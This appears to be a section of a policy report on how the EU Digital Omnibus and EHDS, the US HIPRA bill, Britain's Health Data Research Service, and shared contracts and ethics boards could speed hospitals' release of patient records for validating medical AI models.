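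### The Digital Omnibus

The EHDS creates a new way to get records, while the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other laws. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Some details in the right-hand column come from a June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

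| Question | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| When are coded records personal data? | Never for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone | The present definition stays, with new wording on pseudonymisation |
| Who says when coding is good enough? | The Commission, in technical criteria | The EDPB, in an opinion (June draft) |
| What is scientific research? | A broad range of work, including work with a commercial aim | Autonomous and independent work, which companies may also do (June draft) |
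| Can "legitimate interests" justify using personal data for AI? | Yes | Yes, with the existing right to object |
| Can AI developers use health data without consent under a new exception? | Only traces that they tried to keep out | Only traces that they tried to keep out (June draft) |

The most heated argument has been about how to define personal data. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's version in a joint opinion. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that this version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." Governments disagreed with each other. In comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the present definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing a clearer one.

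The choice between the two versions matters less for hospitals than the argument suggests, because a hospital that keeps the list linking codes to patients would need a legal basis for sharing even under the Commission's version. The developer would gain more certainty from that version. If a developer passes the file to a recipient who could identify the patients, the Commission's wording would make the data personal only for that recipient. The June draft could make them personal for the developer as well, which gives it a good reason to check who its contractors are.

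The provision on AI has drawn the strongest language. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use almost any personal data for AI without asking, including old chats and posts, and that the Council's added safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Supporters reply that the package cuts red tape without lowering standards. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the negotiations, promises "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Under the June draft, companies relying on legitimate interests must also still meet all the GDPR's other requirements. By contrast, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar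 från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has backed away from simplification.

The hopes and fears about the omnibus mostly do not apply to hospital records. Legitimate interests can satisfy Article 6 of the GDPR but not Article 9, which bans the use of health data unless an exception applies and is the harder condition for a medical study to meet. The omnibus would add an exception for AI, but the June draft limits it to sensitive data that end up in a dataset by accident, after the developer has tried to filter them out. A company that asks a hospital for 10,000 pneumonia records wants the health data, so it could not use this exception and would still need consent or the research exception.

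That makes the definition of research the most important part of the omnibus for external validation. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the dispute in the European Parliament, where two committees are jointly responsible for the proposal. Their lead members put forward a joint draft report in June 2026 that largely kept the Commission's definition, but they have since proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence that allows a commercial aim. Some other members want the law to state that testing and validating AI can be research, while others want to exclude AI development altogether. Wyber represents a group that campaigns for researchers' access to knowledge,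 and favours a clear definition over leaving the matter to courts.

Under Kaljurand's wording, a company that tests its own product might lose the research exception and need patients' explicit consent. It might avoid this by paying a university to run the test independently, which would also make the result more believable. Salla's wording would probably cover a first test at new hospitals, but the OECD's guidance excludes routine testing, so an annual check on a model already in use might not count. The Commission's definition has a similar weakness because it requires research to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, and a good validation study often repeats an earlier test on other patients. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, argues in its November 2026 *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* that the definition should depend on methods and include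 studies that check whether earlier results hold up.

A narrow definition could also cause problems for the EHDS, since the Commission says the two laws use the same broad concept of research. A company might then have a permitted purpose under one law but an unclear position under the other.

None of this will be settled soon. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on data protection and online privacy. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

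### An American bill on AI and the minimum necessary

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, would require HHS to explain how HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies to AI. The bill mainly concerns health apps, wearable devices and other products outside HIPAA, but this requirement also covers hospital records.

Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA) called only for guidance from HHS when he introduced it in November 2025 (Senate HELP Committee, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*). The committee's rewritten text of 4 August 2026 would require HHS to issue binding regulations within a year of the bill becoming law. The clause, quoted in Budhraja's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), applies to information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. HHS would have to work with the Food and Drug Administration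 and the federal office for health information technology. It would also have to review the rules at least every three years, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

How HHS defines "validate" could matter a great deal. It could, for example, allow a test to use the model's inputs, the outcome, and the age, sex and ethnicity needed to compare groups. A privacy officer could then approve a request for those fields in an afternoon. But the rule could also be so general that hospitals interpret it differently, or so strict that developers cannot get the extra fields they need to find out why a model failed.

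The bill's section on de-identification would probably slow sharing. It requires at least an expert determination, so removing the 18 listed identifiers would no longer be enough. If this standard also governed hospital records, hospitals would lose the only method that doesn't require an expert for each dataset. Obermeyer asked Congress for nearly the opposite, an easier way to meet the 18-identifier standard. Patients would gain some protection, because a competent expert would consider unusual combinations of facts that the checklist doesn't cover, such as an accident that made the local news. The bill also bans re-identification, with civil penalties, whereas HIPAA leaves that largely to contracts once a hospital has de-identified the records.

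The committee dropped some protections from the original bill, including a requirement that companies receiving hospital records from patients warn those patients that HIPAA no longer protects the information. This warning would have become more useful in 2027, when the revised Privacy Rule makes it easier for patients to get their records. The committee also dropped a study of whether researchers should pay patients for sharing identifiable data.

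The committee approved the rewritten bill by 22 votes to 0. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 4 August as the last step. The bill still needs votes in the full Senate and the House and the president's signature. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Cassidy or someone else will probably have to start again. Stricter state laws would remain in force even if the bill passed.

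### Britain's Health Data Research Service

In April 2025 the British government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, including up to £100 million from Wellcome. The service is meant to give researchers one place to apply for national health data, which they would analyse in secure environments. The 2024 independent review of British health data had recommended something similar. The government appointed a chair and a chief executive and planned to open the service from the end of 2026, so it is too early for any record of how long applications take.

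Funding is the most promising part of the reforms because a national service can use it to employ enough people to process applications and to prepare datasets in advance, as OPTIMAM does with mammograms. The funding may help developers of risk scores sooner than developers of image models, because national datasets are mostly coded data, while most scans are still in hospitals' systems.

The service does not change the duty of confidentiality, section 251 or the national opt-out. It also cannot avoid the kind of dispute that paused Foresight, because much of the most useful information about English patients is in GP records, for which GPs share legal responsibility. If the service opens with records whose use GPs have not accepted, many patients could opt out within weeks, as they did in response to the 2021 scheme for GP records.

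### Shared contracts and a single ethics board

Some reforms, such as master agreements, need no new law. A group of institutions settles the usual questions once, including who may use the data, who owns inventions and who pays for a leak. Each later study then needs only a short description of what it will do. PCORnet, an American network of health systems, works roughly this way. Its members keep their records on their own computers in a common format and have all signed the same data-sharing agreement. Each member runs a researcher's query on its own records and returns the results. This is very close to federated evaluation, and a developer could validate many models with few new negotiations. But members can still decline a study, and the agreement doesn't make it easier to use records from hospitals outside the network.

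There is encouraging but indirect evidence that standard terms save time, though they help only if every office accepts them. OPTIMAM reaches agreement fastest with applicants who accept its standard contract. The NHS hospitals in the spinal fracture project had existing paperwork to copy but still took well over a year.

Researchers have measured single ethics review more directly. In 2010 Todd Wagner and colleagues compared American hospitals that used the National Cancer Institute's central ethics board with hospitals that used their own. Reviews through the central board took about 34 days less and saved research staff about six hours per study. The hospitals had chosen whether to join, so the ones that did may already have been better organised. The studies were also cancer trials, which carry risks that a test on old records does not. Saving a month also matters much less when the whole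 process takes 20 months than when it takes six.

A calculation shows why sharing one review has a limited effect. Suppose eight hospitals each need approval from an ethics board, a contracts office and a privacy office, and each office independently has a 93% chance of finishing within six months. The chance that everyone finishes on time is:

0.93 raised to the number of approvals

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Chance that all eight hospitals are ready in six months |
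|---|---|---|
| Every hospital does everything itself | 24 | 18% |
| One shared ethics board | 17 | 29% |
| Shared board, and a master agreement already signed | 9 | 52% |
| Shared board, master agreement and one shared privacy review | 2 | 86% |

With only a shared ethics board, the study is still more likely to be late than on time. The large gains come when hospitals also stop repeating each other's contract and privacy work. Hospitals have been much slower to share privacy reviews, perhaps because each remains answerable for its own patients' records. The EHDS goes furthest, since an access body in each country decides for all hospitals in that country.

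### Which causes of delay the reforms reach

Centralizing decisions can also shift delays from hospitals to the national access body. Suppose that body receives 1,000 applications a year but has staff to process only 800. After three years, 600 applications are waiting, which is nine months' work. Researchers who used to wait for a slow hospital would still wait, and so would those whose hospital used to decide quickly. The EHDS lets countries reduce this risk by designating "trusted" data holders, such as a well-equipped university hospital, which can assess applications themselves. It also leaves hospitals free to share records voluntarily under the GDPR.

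| Cause of delay | Reform that addresses it | What would still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can refuse or never answer | EHDS duty to supply data | Nothing changes before 2029, and small practices are exempt |
| Nobody knows how much data an AI test may use | S. 3097 | The bill is not law, and HHS would have to write a clear rule |
| Lawyers disagree about coded records | Digital Omnibus and the EDPB's planned opinion | Hospitals that can identify patients still need a legal basis |
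| Offices repeat each other's work | Master agreements, shared ethics boards and EHDS permits | Each hospital must still extract its own data |
| Too few staff | British funding, and fees under the EHDS | Hospitals must find and keep analysts |
| Records do not match | Common formats in the EHDS and PCORnet | Old records, and different definitions of the same outcome |
| Developers will not release a model for testing | None of these | An independent test needs the developer's cooperation |

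The reforms most likely to shorten a validation study are contracts signed in advance, one review that every hospital accepts, and paid staff who prepare the data before a request arrives. Changes to the definition of personal data have attracted the most political attention, but they would do little for a hospital with nobody to extract the records. Advance contracts, a shared review and early data preparation also take little protection away from patients, because they remove repeated checks and keep one careful check. The danger is that a mistake in that one check would affect every hospital, whereas if eight privacy offices look at a project, one of them may notice a problem that the others missed.

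The EHDS should eventually provide figures that are missing today, because it requires access bodies to report publicly on their work every two years, including the average number of days between an application and access to the data. If France took 200 days and Portugal 400, for example, the regulation itself would probably not explain the difference, since it applies to both countries.
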